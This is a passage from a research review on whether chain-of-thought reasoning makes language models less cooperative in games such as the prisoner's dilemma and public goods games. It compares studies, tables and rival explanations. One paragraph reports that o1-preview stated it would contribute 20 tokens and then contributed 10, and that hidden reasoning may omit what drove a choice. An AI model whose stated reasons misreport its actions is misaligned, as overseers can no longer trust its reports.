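| 3 GPT-4o, 1 o1 | 157.5 | 232.5 | 705 |
| 2 GPT-4o, 2 o1 | 120 | 195 | 630 |
| 1 GPT-4o, 3 o1 | 82.5 | 157.5 | 555 |
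| 4 o1 | – | 120 | 480 |

Within each mixed group, an o1 player earns an average of 75 points more than a GPT-4o player, because everyone receives the same share of the pot but o1 keeps an average of 80 of its original points and GPT-4o keeps only 5. Yet each time an o1 player replaces a GPT-4o player, the group's total earnings fall by 75 points. An o1 player grouped with three GPT-4o players earns more than a member of an all-GPT-4o group, but one grouped with three other o1 players earns much less.

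The players then adapted to one another. GPT-4o gave less often as the rounds went on, and its cooperation fell faster in groups with more o1 players. When grouped with GPT-4o, o1 gave somewhat more often than it had at first. In groups with two of each, overall cooperation fell from 57.5% to below 50%, so average earnings fell below 150 points per player per round. As the two models' behaviour converged, o1 also lost most of its advantage from free-riding.

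Part of this result follows from the rules, since any player who gives less often reduces the group's total. But GPT-4o also reacted by giving less, which made the loss larger than o1's choices alone would have caused. The experiment used only the OpenAI models, and the size of the loss depends on the pair of models. If four copies of Claude 3.7 Sonnet each gave 93% of the time, as the model did with thinking switched on, they would earn an average of 193 points each in a single round.

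The all-o1 groups did badly even by a selfish standard. Their players averaged about 119 points a round, while players in a group that always gives earn 200. Once the game had repeated a few times, even a selfish player therefore had good reason to try to establish cooperation. One player could not have changed the result alone, but cooperation in these groups showed no lasting rise over the ten rounds.

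### Why reasoning might lead to selfish choices

Li and Shirado conclude that these models' reasoning abilities did not extend to social intelligence, which they define as the ability to improve outcomes through interaction with others. They are particularly concerned that people may assume a model that reasons well is right about how to treat others, and then use its advice to justify not cooperating.

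The preprint calls for models that can judge when cooperation is worthwhile. Models that always give would be exploited by free-riders, and cooperation between people with harmful aims does harm. The preprint adds that the results don't show that language models are incapable of such judgment, since explicit instructions or further training can make them more cooperative.

They attribute part of the pattern, the generosity of direct answers, to training with human feedback, which uses people's judgements to steer a model towards the responses they prefer. A model first learns from text containing every kind of reply to a social dilemma, and this later training would favour the cooperative ones.

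Li and Shirado attribute the selfishness of reasoned answers to competition. In the preprint, they trace the reasoning techniques back to programs built to beat experts at poker, a zero-sum game in which one player can win only what others lose. The published version emphasizes more the tasks used to train and evaluate reasoning models, such as board games and academic exams, where success can mean outperforming others. Psychologists have found that people who see a situation as zero-sum find it harder to cooperate, and Li and Shirado suggest that reasoning models may have acquired a similar tendency.

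They present this as a possible explanation but did not test it, and some of their own results fit it poorly. If training with human feedback made direct answers cooperative, V3 should have cooperated in more than 3 of 100 prisoner's dilemmas. If training on reasoning tasks made models treat a game as a contest, it is unclear why Claude kept giving almost every time. Exams are also not really zero-sum, since one model's correct answer doesn't make another's wrong. But exams do reward finding the single right answer, and a model trained that way might look for one in a social dilemma too. For a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, the standard answer in game theory textbooks is to defect.

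The first experiment also counts against any explanation based only on how developers train reasoning models. GPT-4o is not a reasoning model, yet its cooperation fell from 96% to 33% when the researchers only asked it to write out its steps.

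## Reasoning models in groups that can reward and punish

In the ten-round game in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, players could respond to a free-rider only by giving less themselves. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) also let models reward and punish one another. Contributing may then be in a player's own interest, because it can earn rewards and avoid punishment. The social heuristics hypothesis does not predict that deliberation will reduce this kind of strategic cooperation, but the reasoning models still contributed less than the other models.

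### The rules and payoffs

Seven copies of one model play 15 rounds. In each round, every copy joins either a group whose members can reward and punish one another or a group without sanctions. It then receives 20 tokens and decides how many to put into its group's pot. The researchers multiply the pot by 1.6 and divide it equally among that group's members.

Every player gets another 20 tokens, which members of the sanctioning group can spend to reward or punish each other. Each token spent on a reward adds 1 token to the recipient's total, and each token spent on punishment takes away 3.

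If all seven join the same group and contribute everything, each receives 32 tokens from the pot and keeps the other 20, for a total of 52. If nobody contributes, each ends with 40. In a group of seven, each contributed token returns only about 0.23 tokens to the contributor, a net loss of 0.77. But a single punishment token cancels the gain from withholding almost four tokens.

The rules also determine what a group earns as a whole. Each contributed token adds 0.6 tokens to the total, a reward only moves a token from one player to another, and a punishment destroys 4 tokens. So

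average earnings per player = 40 + 0.6 × average contribution − 4 × average number of punishment tokens spent

The prompts did not suggest a goal. Each copy saw its own choices, reasons and results from the previous five rounds, along with anonymous results for everyone.

### What the models contributed

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues ran the games between January and March 2025. All the reasoning models came from OpenAI, including o3-mini, which the researchers tested at three settings of reasoning effort. These settings control how much the model reasons before answering.

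| | Average contribution (out of 20) | Decisions to join the sanctioning group | Average earnings per round | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Non-reasoning models** | | | | |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.71 | 99.6% | 46.83 | 5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.88 | 58.9% | 41.40 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.34 | 98.5% | 45.71 | 5 |
| GPT-4o | 13.71 | 97.5% | 48.07 | 5 |
| **Reasoning models** | | | | |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.57 | 70.5% | 36.95 | 1 |
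| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.07 | 100% | 41.47 | 5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.28 | 42.9% | 43.71 | 5 |
| o1-preview | 9.24 | 47.6% | 43.49 | 1 |
| o1-mini | 5.39 | 28.0% | 39.83 | 5 |
| **People (2006)** | 18.3, sanctioning group only | 92.9% in the last round | – | 7 groups |

Every non-reasoning model contributed more on average than every reasoning model. But o1-preview and o3-mini at high effort each played only once because of the cost. A run cost about $55 with o1-preview and 19 cents with GPT-4o-mini. The seven copies of a model in a run respond to one another, so a run is closer to one observation than to seven, and a second run might have gone quite differently.

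Contrary to the main result, o3-mini's average contribution rose with reasoning effort, from 9.28 at low effort to 11.07 at medium and 12.57 at high. The high-effort figure comes from a single run, but the rise from low to medium does not depend on it. The gap between the two kinds of model therefore does not show whether the amount of reasoning or the models' training is responsible.

As o3-mini's reasoning effort increased, it contributed more but earned less. At high effort, it earned less than the 40 tokens each player would have had if nobody had contributed, rewarded or punished. The earnings formula and the reported averages imply that each copy spent about 0.5 tokens per round on punishment at low effort, 1.3 at medium and 2.6 at high. This suggests that earnings fell because of punishment, which at high effort would have destroyed more than the contributions created.

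The high-effort average also combines mostly high and low contributions. Copies contributed at least 15 tokens in 66% of decisions and 5 or fewer in 30%. At low effort, they never contributed 15 or more, but they contributed 5 or fewer in only 7% of decisions.

### Inside and outside the sanctioning group

The figure for people comes from a 2006 experiment by Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach. *Endogenous Institution Choice in Social Dilemmas* (Gürerk, 2007) also describes the experiment, in which 84 people played 30 rounds in groups of 12. The average of 18.3 tokens covers only people in the sanctioning group, whereas the models' averages cover models both inside and outside it. People outside the sanctioning group contributed 2.9 tokens on average.

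Only 37% of people joined the sanctioning group in the first round, when the average contribution across both groups was about 9 tokens. By the last round, the average was about 18. Llama's copies almost always joined the sanctioning group, so its average can fairly be compared with the human figure, but o1-mini's cannot.

The human benchmark also varies from place to place. Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,008 people in seven European laboratories (*The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited*). In five laboratories, the results met all of the study's criteria for a successful replication. In the last round, members of the sanctioning group contributed an average of 19.8 tokens in Zurich but 10.7 in Valencia.

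Some reasoning models look more like people when copies that joined the sanctioning group are separated from those that stayed out. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues count a contribution of 5 tokens or fewer as free-riding. For three of the reasoning models, free-riding was about as common as staying out of the sanctioning group. If copies outside that group contributed nothing, the averages imply the following contributions inside it.

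| | Decisions to stay outside | Free-riding decisions | Implied average contribution inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 72.0% | 69.3% | 19.3 |
| o1-preview | 52.4% | 51.4% | 19.4 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 29.5% | 29.5% | 17.8 |

These implied averages are upper limits, and o1-mini's in particular would be much lower if copies outside the group contributed even a few tokens. Still, the pattern resembles the human one, in which people contribute a lot where players can punish and little where they can't. By contrast, GPT-4o-mini stayed outside the group in 41% of its decisions and never contributed as little as 5 tokens. The models may therefore differ mainly in what they do when nobody can punish them, although o3-mini at low effort is an exception because it mostly stayed outside but rarely contributed so little.

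High contributions inside the group can also be selfish. A player alone in a group gets back 1.6 tokens for each token contributed, and one copy of o1-preview worked out that it could earn 52 tokens this way. In the human experiment, a person alone in a group could not contribute.

Newer reasoning models also respond strongly to the other player's behaviour. In the repeated prisoner's dilemmas that de Melo and colleagues studied, Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3 and GPT 5.2 cooperated in 91% of rounds with partners who followed a generous strategy and 18% of rounds with partners who followed an extortionate one.

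### Four patterns over time

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues sort the groups into four patterns. In groups of non-reasoning models, cooperation rose and stayed high. One copy of Llama contributed 10 tokens in the first round, 18 in the third and 20 by the sixth.

With o1-mini, contributions fell towards zero as copies left the sanctioning group. One copy joined that group in the first round and contributed 10 tokens, but the others punished it so heavily that it finished the round with about −11. It then moved to the other group, contributed nothing, and gave its bad experience as a reason for staying there.

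At low and medium effort, o3-mini's contributions hardly changed. One copy at medium effort contributed exactly 10 tokens in all 15 rounds. When everyone contributes 10 tokens and nobody rewards or punishes, each player earns 46 tokens, 6 fewer than with full contributions. Non-reasoning models can be similarly rigid. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, found that the contributions of non-reasoning Qwen 2.5 models stayed flat or rose over ten rounds, while people's fell.

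The remaining groups, o1-preview and o3-mini at high effort, swung between cooperating and defecting. One copy of o1-preview left the sanctioning group in the fourth round for a safe 40 tokens. It later returned, and in the ninth round it earned 66 because other members rewarded it. But each of these models played only one run, which is too few to show whether it typically swings this way.

Early on, people also had a reason to leave the sanctioning group. In their first round, its members earned 38 tokens on average, while people outside it earned 44. According to Gürerk, a minority of at least 15% contributed a lot and punished free-riders from the start, even though this cost them tokens. From the fifth round, high contributors in the sanctioning group earned more than free-riders outside it, and others joined them. Seven copies of one model may lack such a minority, because they differ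 only in their experiences and in the randomness of their output.

### The reasons the models gave

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues prompted every model to give its reasons before its decision, so even the non-reasoning models wrote a short chain of thought. They then had GPT-4o sort these reasons into 15 categories, such as fostering cooperation, avoiding risk or protecting a reputation, and a reason could fall into several of them. They checked some of the labels by hand. The table compares the reasons for contributions in the increasingly cooperative groups with those in the increasingly defecting ones.

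| Reasons for a contribution | Cooperating groups | Defecting groups |
|---|---|---|
| Any economic reason, such as raising one's own earnings | 86.4% | 92.0% |
| Fostering cooperation | 91.5% | 28.1% |
| What game theory predicts a self-interested player will do | 3.6% | 35.9% |
| Free-riding on others' contributions | 0.1% | 28.3% |

Both kinds of group gave economic reasons most of the time, but they connected earnings to cooperation differently. A copy of Llama wrote that contributing 20 tokens would "maximize the project's earnings and, by extension, my own payoff". In a group of seven, contributing raises the contributor's own payoff only if it attracts rewards or leads others to contribute more. Llama also mentioned possible rewards, so its choice may have been strategic. But it may also have misread the payoffs, a mistake Recalde and colleagues found among many people who decided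 quickly.

When explaining which group they chose to join, models in the defecting groups more often cited avoiding complexity (27% against 0.4%), while those in the cooperating groups more often cited wanting to influence how the game went (69% against 30%).

These reasons show which arguments a model produces, but they are weak evidence of what caused its choices. A player who contributes nothing will give a reason that mentions free-riding, so the label may only restate the choice. The cooperating groups were all non-reasoning models and the defecting groups were all o1-mini, so they differ in much more than their arguments. OpenAI's reasoning models also produce a hidden chain of thought before they answer, and the stated reason may omit the parts that affected the choice. In one round, a copy of o1-preview wrote that it would contribute 20 tokens and then contributed 10.

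The reasons could still influence later choices, because each copy's history included the ones it had given earlier. Removing or replacing them would test whether an argument for free-riding makes a model keep free-riding.

### Rewards instead of punishment

People spent 1.66 punishment tokens for every reward token. Every model spent more on rewards than on punishment, with ratios ranging from almost zero for GPT-4o to 0.88 for o3-mini at high effort. Llama's ratio was 0.06, although its contributions matched those of people in the sanctioning group.

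In people, punishment appears to support cooperation more than rewards do. Gürerk reports that each punishment token a person received was associated with a rise of about 0.44 tokens in their contribution from one round to the next, while rewards had no reliable effect. In a further experiment, a group that could only punish did as well as one that could both punish and reward. Contributions in a group that could only reward started fairly high but later fell to low levels.

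Rewards probably worked differently among the models. One copy of Llama rewarded all the others equally for contributing everything. If every member does this, each gets back as many tokens as it gave. Such rewards may express approval, but they do little to make contributing more profitable than keeping the tokens.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues doubt whether models that rely on rewards understand deterrence, but Llama never free-rode, so its groups had few players to deter. Gürerk notes that a credible threat makes actual punishment unnecessary in people too. Adding a scripted free-rider to a group of Llama copies would show whether they punish when they have reason to.

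Models do punish readily in some other games, but without the benefit that punishment brings people. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) tested 11 models in a public goods game with costly punishment. Contributions fell most among the models that spent the most on punishment. Punishment may have reduced contributions, or falling contributions may have led to more punishment.

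### Changing the rules and the wording

To check whether the results depended on the details of the game, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues repeated it with Llama and o1-mini, once for each change to the rules. The table shows contributions as a share of what players could give.

| Version of the game | Llama-3.3-70B | o1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original rules | 93.5% | 26.9% |
| Pot multiplied by 1.2 | 93.7% | 19.8% |
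| Pot multiplied by 2.5 | 94.0% | 7.1% |
| Punishment removes 1 token instead of 3 | 94.0% | 30.7% |
| Punishment costs 3 tokens instead of 1 | 92.3% | 16.7% |
| 10 tokens to contribute | 94.7% | 49.6% |
| 40 tokens to contribute | 85.8% | 15.1% |

The gap between the two models remained in every version. Llama kept contributing when punishment became weaker or more expensive, which suggests that the threat of punishment did not sustain its cooperation. Oddly, o1-mini contributed least when the pot grew by a factor of 2.5, even though contributing then costs the player less and helps the group more. With only one run per version, this could be chance.

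The researchers also described the game as a community project, with an "Independent" and an "Accountable" group. Llama contributed 94.0%, almost exactly as before. The new prompt asked for the contribution before the reason, so Llama apparently didn't need to write its argument first to cooperate. o1-mini's free-riding fell from 69% of decisions to 46%, although the model joined the sanctioning group no more often. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that the basic contrast between reasoning and non-reasoning models does not depend on the wording. Their checks support this for the two models with the highest and lowest contributions, but they did not test the models in between, where the gap is much smaller.

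## Is reasoning itself the cause in language models?

The 2025 studies found that reasoning models gave and contributed less than models that answer directly. The simplest explanation is that writing out a chain of thought leads a model to the selfish choice. But the difference could also come from the additional training that reasoning models go through, or from the prompts, none of which said what the player should want. The order of the options, a model's knowledge of famous games, or a trained habit of agreeing could matter too.

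### How well each comparison isolates reasoning

Comparing two models, such as GPT-4o and o1, gives the weakest evidence about whether reasoning is the cause, because their training differs too. *The Curse of Rationality in Dynamic Public Goods Games* compares two models that are even less closely matched, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B and Meta's Llama3-8B, in a game where players had to pay into a project for some time before it returned anything. Qwen tended to free-ride and its groups stalled, while Llama's groups reached the profitable stage. The study treats Qwen as the better reasoner and Llama as the more intuitive model, but they come from different companies and differ in far more than how they reason.

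Asking one model to write out its steps keeps the training fixed but changes the prompt. The wording Li and Shirado used with GPT-4o could suggest that they wanted a calculation.

Comparing the same model with its thinking mode on and off is the best way to isolate the effect of reasoning. Turning thinking on greatly reduced cooperation in Qwen3-30B but not in Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Even this comparison doesn't fully isolate reasoning, because developers also train the thinking mode. A model may have learned to choose differently whenever the mode is on, regardless of what its chain of thought contains. Researchers could test this by replacing the chain of thought with neutral text of the same length.

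In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test, in which copies of each of seven open-weight models played one another for up to 500 rounds. Each model played in two conditions, one where it wrote out its reasoning before choosing and one where it gave only its choice. The researchers also varied how many earlier rounds the players could see, from none to 80.

The prisoner's dilemma had the same payoffs as Li and Shirado's. The public goods game had three players and a pot that grew by half. The table shows how often the models cooperated when they could not see earlier rounds.

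| Model | Prisoner's dilemma, direct answer | Prisoner's dilemma, with reasoning | Public goods game, direct answer | Public goods game, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 99.9% | 2.7% | 0.0% | 8.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100.0% | 36.0% | 100.0% | 2.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 100.0% | 37.2% | 33.8% | 11.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.8% | 42.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 87.0% | 47.4% | 16.0% | 4.2% |
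| Llama-4-Scout-17B | 100.0% | 54.4% | 100.0% | 3.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 100.0% | 81.7% | 94.9% | 65.6% |

Reasoning lowered cooperation in all seven models in the prisoner's dilemma and in five of the seven in the public goods game. Additional training can't explain these differences, since each row compares a model with itself. However, players asked to reason were also told to consider the rules and their long-term objective, and that instruction could itself have affected cooperation. The two GPT-OSS models are reasoning models, so they may have reasoned without showing it even when asked for only an answer.

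The gap in the prisoner's dilemma disappeared when players could see one earlier round. Every model then cooperated at least 99% of the time, with or without reasoning. Cooperating serves a player's own interest in such a repeated game, so a self-interested player who reasons well should cooperate. Reasoning therefore does not always make these models less cooperative.

### What the model is supposed to want

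People bring their own goals to an experiment. A language model also needs a goal to reason about a game, but neither Li and Shirado nor Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues gave it one. In the run that Li and Shirado quote, GPT-4o chose to maximise its self-interest. Perhaps reasoning leads a model without a stated goal to adopt the one that game theory usually assumes, rather than making the model selfish.

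An unstated goal can't fully explain the effect of reasoning, because two versions of a model can behave differently even when given the same goal. Liu and colleagues told every player to maximise its total payoff in the long run and said there was a 99% chance of another round. When no history was visible, the two versions still behaved very differently.

However, the goal they chose doesn't clearly favour either action. A player that sees no history can't reward or punish its partner, which makes keeping the points attractive. But according to the prompt, the partner would see the player's choice in later rounds, which is a reason to cooperate. The reasoning versions may have given more weight to the first point than to the second.

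When Tewolde and colleagues told models to maximise their own points, Google's Gemini 3 Flash defected consistently in one-shot games, with and without reasoning. Its direct answers were already selfish, so the difference between the two disappeared. Tewolde and colleagues speculate that developers now train even their non-reasoning models on text written by reasoning models. If so, switching reasoning off no longer removes its influence, and newer models are poor subjects for testing whether reasoning reduces cooperation.

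Assigning a role can change a model's choices considerably. Ou, Eikmans and colleagues (2025), in *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning*, had ChatGPT-4, Claude and Bard play trust games between November 2023 and January 2024. Senders had 12 points and could pass on 0, 4, 8 or 12, which the researchers tripled, and receivers decided how much to return. Each model played first without a role, then as a selfish player and as an unselfish one. The role affected choices more than the choice of model or whether the game was repeated. With no role or an unselfish one, ChatGPT-4 showed more trust and returned more than people did. When told to be selfish, all three models showed less trust and returned less than people.

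Ou and colleagues did not vary how much the models reasoned. They also collected 30 one-shot games from a single request and had the models play without roles before assigning them, so the choices were not independent. But if one word about motives matters this much, researchers who leave the motive open can't easily tell what reasoning adds. They could settle the question by testing each of three goals (the player's own points, the group's total and none) with reasoning on and off. If reasoning only helps a model pursue its goal, it should raise contributions when the goal is the group's total.

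Information about the partner can also give a selfish player a reason to cooperate. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), researchers told models how similar their partner was, on a scale from 0% to 100%. Suppose a player takes this score, s, as the chance that its partner will make the same choice. With Li and Shirado's payoffs, the expected points are

giving: 200s

keeping: 100s + 300(1 − s) = 300 − 200s

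Giving earns more when s is above 75%. The similarity signals induced cooperation, but their effect varied drastically between models. Models that reasoned more followed the researchers' formal account more closely. With only 10 samples for each decision, the individual cooperation rates are imprecise, but the result shows that reasoning can lead a model towards cooperation in a dilemma where defection is the best choice under the standard analysis.

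### The order of the options

Cooperation was always the first option in Li and Shirado's games. Both versions of a model saw the same order, so a preference for the first option can create a gap between them only if it is stronger in one version. A model that answers directly might tend to pick the first option, and reasoning might weaken that tendency. Reasoning would then lower cooperation when cooperation comes first and raise it when cooperation comes last.

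Liu and colleagues' results are some evidence against this, although they didn't vary the order of the options either. Cooperation was the first option in their public goods game, yet Gemma never chose it when it answered directly without history. Cooperation also came first in their version of the trust game, in which both players choose at once, and no model chose it more than 10% of the time under the same conditions. In the traveler's dilemma, where two players each make a claim and the lower claim earns a bonus, the cooperative choice came last, and Llama-3.3-70B chose it every time when it answered directly.

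Affonso randomised the order of the options and the letters labelling them. In these games, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39.3% of the time in one thinking setting and 39.8% in the other. Together with the small difference between the two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash, this is the best evidence against a general effect of reasoning. But the models could write text before each choice even with the thinking mode off, so Affonso may have compared a little reasoning with a lot. That comparison could miss much of an effect, because most of the fall in cooperation in Li and Shirado's first experiment came with the first few reasoning steps.

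Cooperation depends heavily on the experiment's design. In Liu and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated almost every time once it could see an earlier round. In Affonso's cooperation games, the same model cooperated 14.3% of the time after its partner had cooperated and 22.2% after its partner had defected. The order of the options may explain part of the difference, but Affonso also used different games and partners, and told players how many rounds there would be.

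### Recognising a famous game

A reasoning model may recognise the prisoner's dilemma and repeat the textbook answer, which is to defect, instead of working out what to do.

Renaming the game is one way to test this. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) called the two options blue and yellow and discouraged explicit game theory. Several models still cooperated more than people, whose cooperation rate was 56.1% with a fixed partner and 28.5% when partners changed. These models' cooperation therefore doesn't seem to depend on the familiar names. But the study doesn't show why reasoning models defect, and a model can recognise a prisoner's dilemma from its payoffs whatever the options are called.

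Changing the payoffs is a better test, because a memorised answer shouldn't depend on them. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* found that models' choices changed fairly predictably with the payoffs. This suggests the models were doing more than repeating an answer, although they could have learned the standard method of analysis from textbooks.

*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) avoids the textbook answer by using a task in which agents lose nothing by helping. The agents wrote private thoughts before each action. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 used terms such as "leverage" and "bargaining position" 373 times in these thoughts. Both o3 and GPT-5-mini wrote about trading, although the task had no market. GPT-4.1-mini rarely planned to withhold anything but still did badly because it was not competent enough.

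This supports the causal reading, since withholding help is not the textbook answer when helping requires no sacrifice. It also makes the reasoning look less like sound self-interest and more like a habit of treating every encounter as a negotiation. But the comparison is again between different models, and the researchers acknowledge that the thoughts may justify choices rather than determine them. A defender of the causal reading could add that recognising a game and applying its textbook answer is itself reasoning, but the claim that reasoning causes defection would then apply only to situations that resemble a textbook example.

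### Whether direct answers are just agreeable

Models' high rate of cooperation when they answer without reasoning also needs explaining. If it comes from training with human feedback, a model that hasn't considered the payoffs may pick the option that sounds nicest. Reasoning would then remove superficial politeness rather than real concern for others.

Whether a model cooperates by default depends on the game, or perhaps on how the prompt describes it, so a general habit of being agreeable doesn't explain the results. When Gemma answered directly without history, it cooperated 99.9% of the time in the prisoner's dilemma and never in the public goods game. Llama-3.3-70B always cooperated in both of those games but never in the trust game.

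Reasoning also does not always remove a cooperative tendency. Affonso found that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 cooperated in about 57% of final rounds, even though the end of the game was known and nobody could retaliate. Fairness and mutual benefit appeared in their written reasoning. Google's Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in more than half of the games through the ninth round, but never in the tenth. Affonso thinks the companies' training methods produced these differences, but notes that the Claude models may not have worked backwards from the end of the game. Each of these models also played each fixed opponent only once per game.

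Changes between model generations also fit a training-based explanation. In Affonso's data, cooperation among OpenAI's small models fell from 50.3% with GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% with GPT-5 Nano, while among Google's Flash models it rose from 8.3% to 56.8%. If better reasoning always reduced cooperation, both companies' models should have become less cooperative as they improved.

The most direct test of whether training on human preferences created the cooperative default would compare models before and after that training, with and without reasoning. If it did, reasoning should make little difference to a model that hasn't yet had the training. Reasoning could be the cause of reduced cooperation either way, because it could move a model away from its default wherever that default came from. But the test would show whether reasoning suppresses concern for others or only a polite manner of replying.

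### When players can respond to each other

In repeated games, reasoning can help a model adapt to its partner. De Melo and colleagues found that the partner's strategy influenced reasoning models more than non-reasoning ones. The reasoning models cooperated in 61.9% of rounds with partners who had a good reputation and 41.5% with partners who had a bad one. The emotions that partners expressed made no difference.

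In Liu and colleagues' experiments, reasoning sometimes raised cooperation. When Gemma could see two earlier rounds of the public goods game, it never contributed if it answered directly but contributed 74.0% of the time if it reasoned. But that contrast may depend on a detail of the prompt. When Gemma answered directly, it contributed 79.2% of the time with three visible rounds and never with five. Several other models' contribution rates without reasoning also moved close to their rates with reasoning at exactly three rounds, so those runs may have differed in some way the researchers don't describe.

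Longer histories made reasoning more harmful to cooperation. With 80 visible rounds, reasoning lowered it in 17 of the 28 combinations of model and game, raised it in four and made no difference in seven. Some of the changes were small, but Llama-3.3-70B's cooperation in the trust game fell from 100% to 6.9%.

Liu and colleagues call this effect of long histories the memory curse. They argue that models given a long record write more about past defections and less about future benefits, which makes retaliation easier to justify. To test whether the record's length or its content was responsible, they kept the trust game's history at 80 rounds but replaced all except the last two with invented rounds of mutual cooperation. Cooperation recovered substantially in all five models tested, so the record's content mattered.

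This result is hard to reconcile with the view that reasoning simply helps a model pursue its own interest. Mutual cooperation paid more than mutual defection in each of these games, and the players expected many more rounds, so models that reasoned themselves into lasting retaliation served their stated goal badly.

The amount of reasoning has no consistent effect either. In the earlier results, o3-mini contributed more at higher reasoning effort, while GPT-4o gave less often when it had to write more steps. These results don't contradict each other, since the experiments used different games, but they show that more reasoning doesn't always make a model less cooperative.

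### Restoring cooperation

If reasoning lowers cooperation through the arguments it contains, training a model to write different arguments should raise cooperation. Liu and colleagues collected public goods game reasoning about long-term benefits and fine-tuned Mistral-7B on it. They tested the model with 80 visible rounds.

| Game | Cooperation before training | Cooperation after training |
|---|---|---|
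| Public goods game | 50.3% | 99.9% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 85.3% | 100.0% |
| Trust game | 34.8% | 100.0% |
| Traveler's dilemma | 16.6% | 95.9% |

Mistral's scores on general tests of mathematics, knowledge and programming hardly changed after training. Liu and colleagues selected the training examples by their style of reasoning, not by the final choice. But 98% of the selected examples ended in cooperation, so the model could have learned to cooperate without learning the style of reasoning. It could even have learned to pick a particular label, since the listed rules use the same label for cooperation in the first three games.

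The traveler's dilemma is the most informative of the four games because its cooperative choice had a different label. Cooperation rose there too, although at some other history lengths 12% to 25% of runs collapsed into defection. The experiment therefore gives reasonable evidence that reasoning can support cooperation, and weaker evidence that the style of the arguments made the difference.

Communication can increase cooperation without further training. In *The Curse of Rationality in Dynamic Public Goods Games*, players cooperated more, and more steadily, when they exchanged commitments to specific amounts, while vague slogans helped only a little. Groups that mixed different models were also more likely to get past the early stage in which contributions bring no return.

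Another approach is to leave the models selfish and change the game. Tewolde and colleagues tried this with six models and four dilemmas. Under repetition, players met the same partner again. Under reputation, they met new partners but could see how those partners had behaved. Under mediation, they could let a third party choose for them according to a plan that everyone knew. Under contracts, they could agree to pay one another for particular choices. The table gives average payoffs, scaled so that 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 100 is the payoff when everyone cooperates.

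| Version of the game | All six models | Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning | Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot | 7 | 9 | 13 |
| Reputation, partner's own record | 32 | 28 | 20 |
| Reputation, with the records of earlier partners | 23 | 15 | 9 |
| Repetition | 59 | 63 | 65 |
| Mediation | 70 | 87 | 85 |
| Contracts | 80 | 106 | 114 |

Contracts and mediation recovered most of what the models lost by defecting, while reputation helped much less. A single model can score above 100 under contracts because the others may pay it. When the models explained why they cooperated, they mostly cited their own payoffs. Switching reasoning on or off changed Gemini's results by no more than the margin of error in most versions. These results are payoffs, not cooperation rates, so two versions of a model could earn the same while behaving differently. Still, nothing here suggests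 that reasoning prevents a model from cooperating when cooperating raises its payoff.

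## Do the human and machine results show the same thing?

Li and Shirado took their title from Rand, Greene and Nowak's 2012 paper and concluded that reasoning models mirror the human pattern. This could mean simply that people and models both give less after more reasoning, or that they do so for the same reason. The pooled experiments cast doubt on whether people give much less after more reasoning. A shared cause would also require models to have something like the habits that the social heuristics hypothesis attributes to people.

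### The case for a shared pattern

The hypothesis is that people learn from social life to cooperate by default, and that explicit calculation can override this default. Language models seem to have counterparts to both the default and the override. Developers train them to give replies that people prefer, and most of the models that Li and Shirado tested cooperated when they answered directly. GPT-4o cooperated far less when asked to write out its steps. A diagram in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* shows the same two systems at work in people and in models.

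Li and Shirado were more cautious in the preprint, where they noted that AI need not follow human patterns because the two kinds of intelligence work so differently.

Comparing a model before and after preference training can test the analogy between that training and social life. Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) did this in *Coopshift* with seven families of small open models. Each family had three versions: a base model trained only to continue text, one fine-tuned on example replies, and one trained further on preferences or rewards. Copies of each version played one another for 200 rounds. The table shows how often they cooperated when they could see the last 40 rounds, with ranges across four payoff levels.

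| Version of the model | Public goods game | Prisoner's dilemma with three players |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 57–60% | 53–54% |
| Fine-tuned on example replies | 34–43% | 13–16% |
| Further trained on preferences or rewards | 31–42% | 9–12% |

The trained models cooperated less in repeated games, where cooperating can benefit a player. If this training worked like social life, it should have made them cooperate more. However, the base models' cooperation may not have come from generosity. In the prisoner's dilemma, they cooperated slightly more than half the time whatever the payoffs, much as a player choosing at random would. All the models wrote a reason before choosing, so these results don't measure how they choose without one.

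One result fits the analogy better. In a one-shot public goods game, the models with preference or reward training contributed 8.6 percentage points more often than the fine-tuned versions, but this difference disappeared in repeated play. Such training may teach a model to choose the agreeable option in a single exchange, which differs from a habit that people acquire because their partners return favours and punish selfishness.

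### A much larger effect in models

In experiments that don't induce emotion, encouraging people to rely on intuition raises their contributions by 1 or 2 percentage points on average. Li and Shirado made ten comparisons with language models in all-or-nothing cooperation games. Reasoning lowered cooperation by 23 to 100 percentage points in seven of them and by 6 points or less in the other three.

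This contrast is weaker evidence than it seems, because leanings towards giving vary widely between people but only slightly between runs of the same model. Suppose a player gives whenever its leaning is above zero, and reasoning lowers every player's leaning by 3 units. With normally distributed leanings and invented values, the same 3-unit drop changes the share of people who give and the share of runs that give by very different amounts.

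| | Standard deviation of leanings | Average leaning, before → after | Share who give, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 different people | 10 | 1.5 → −1.5 | 56% → 44% |
| 100 runs of one model | 1 | 1.5 → −1.5 | 93% → 7% |

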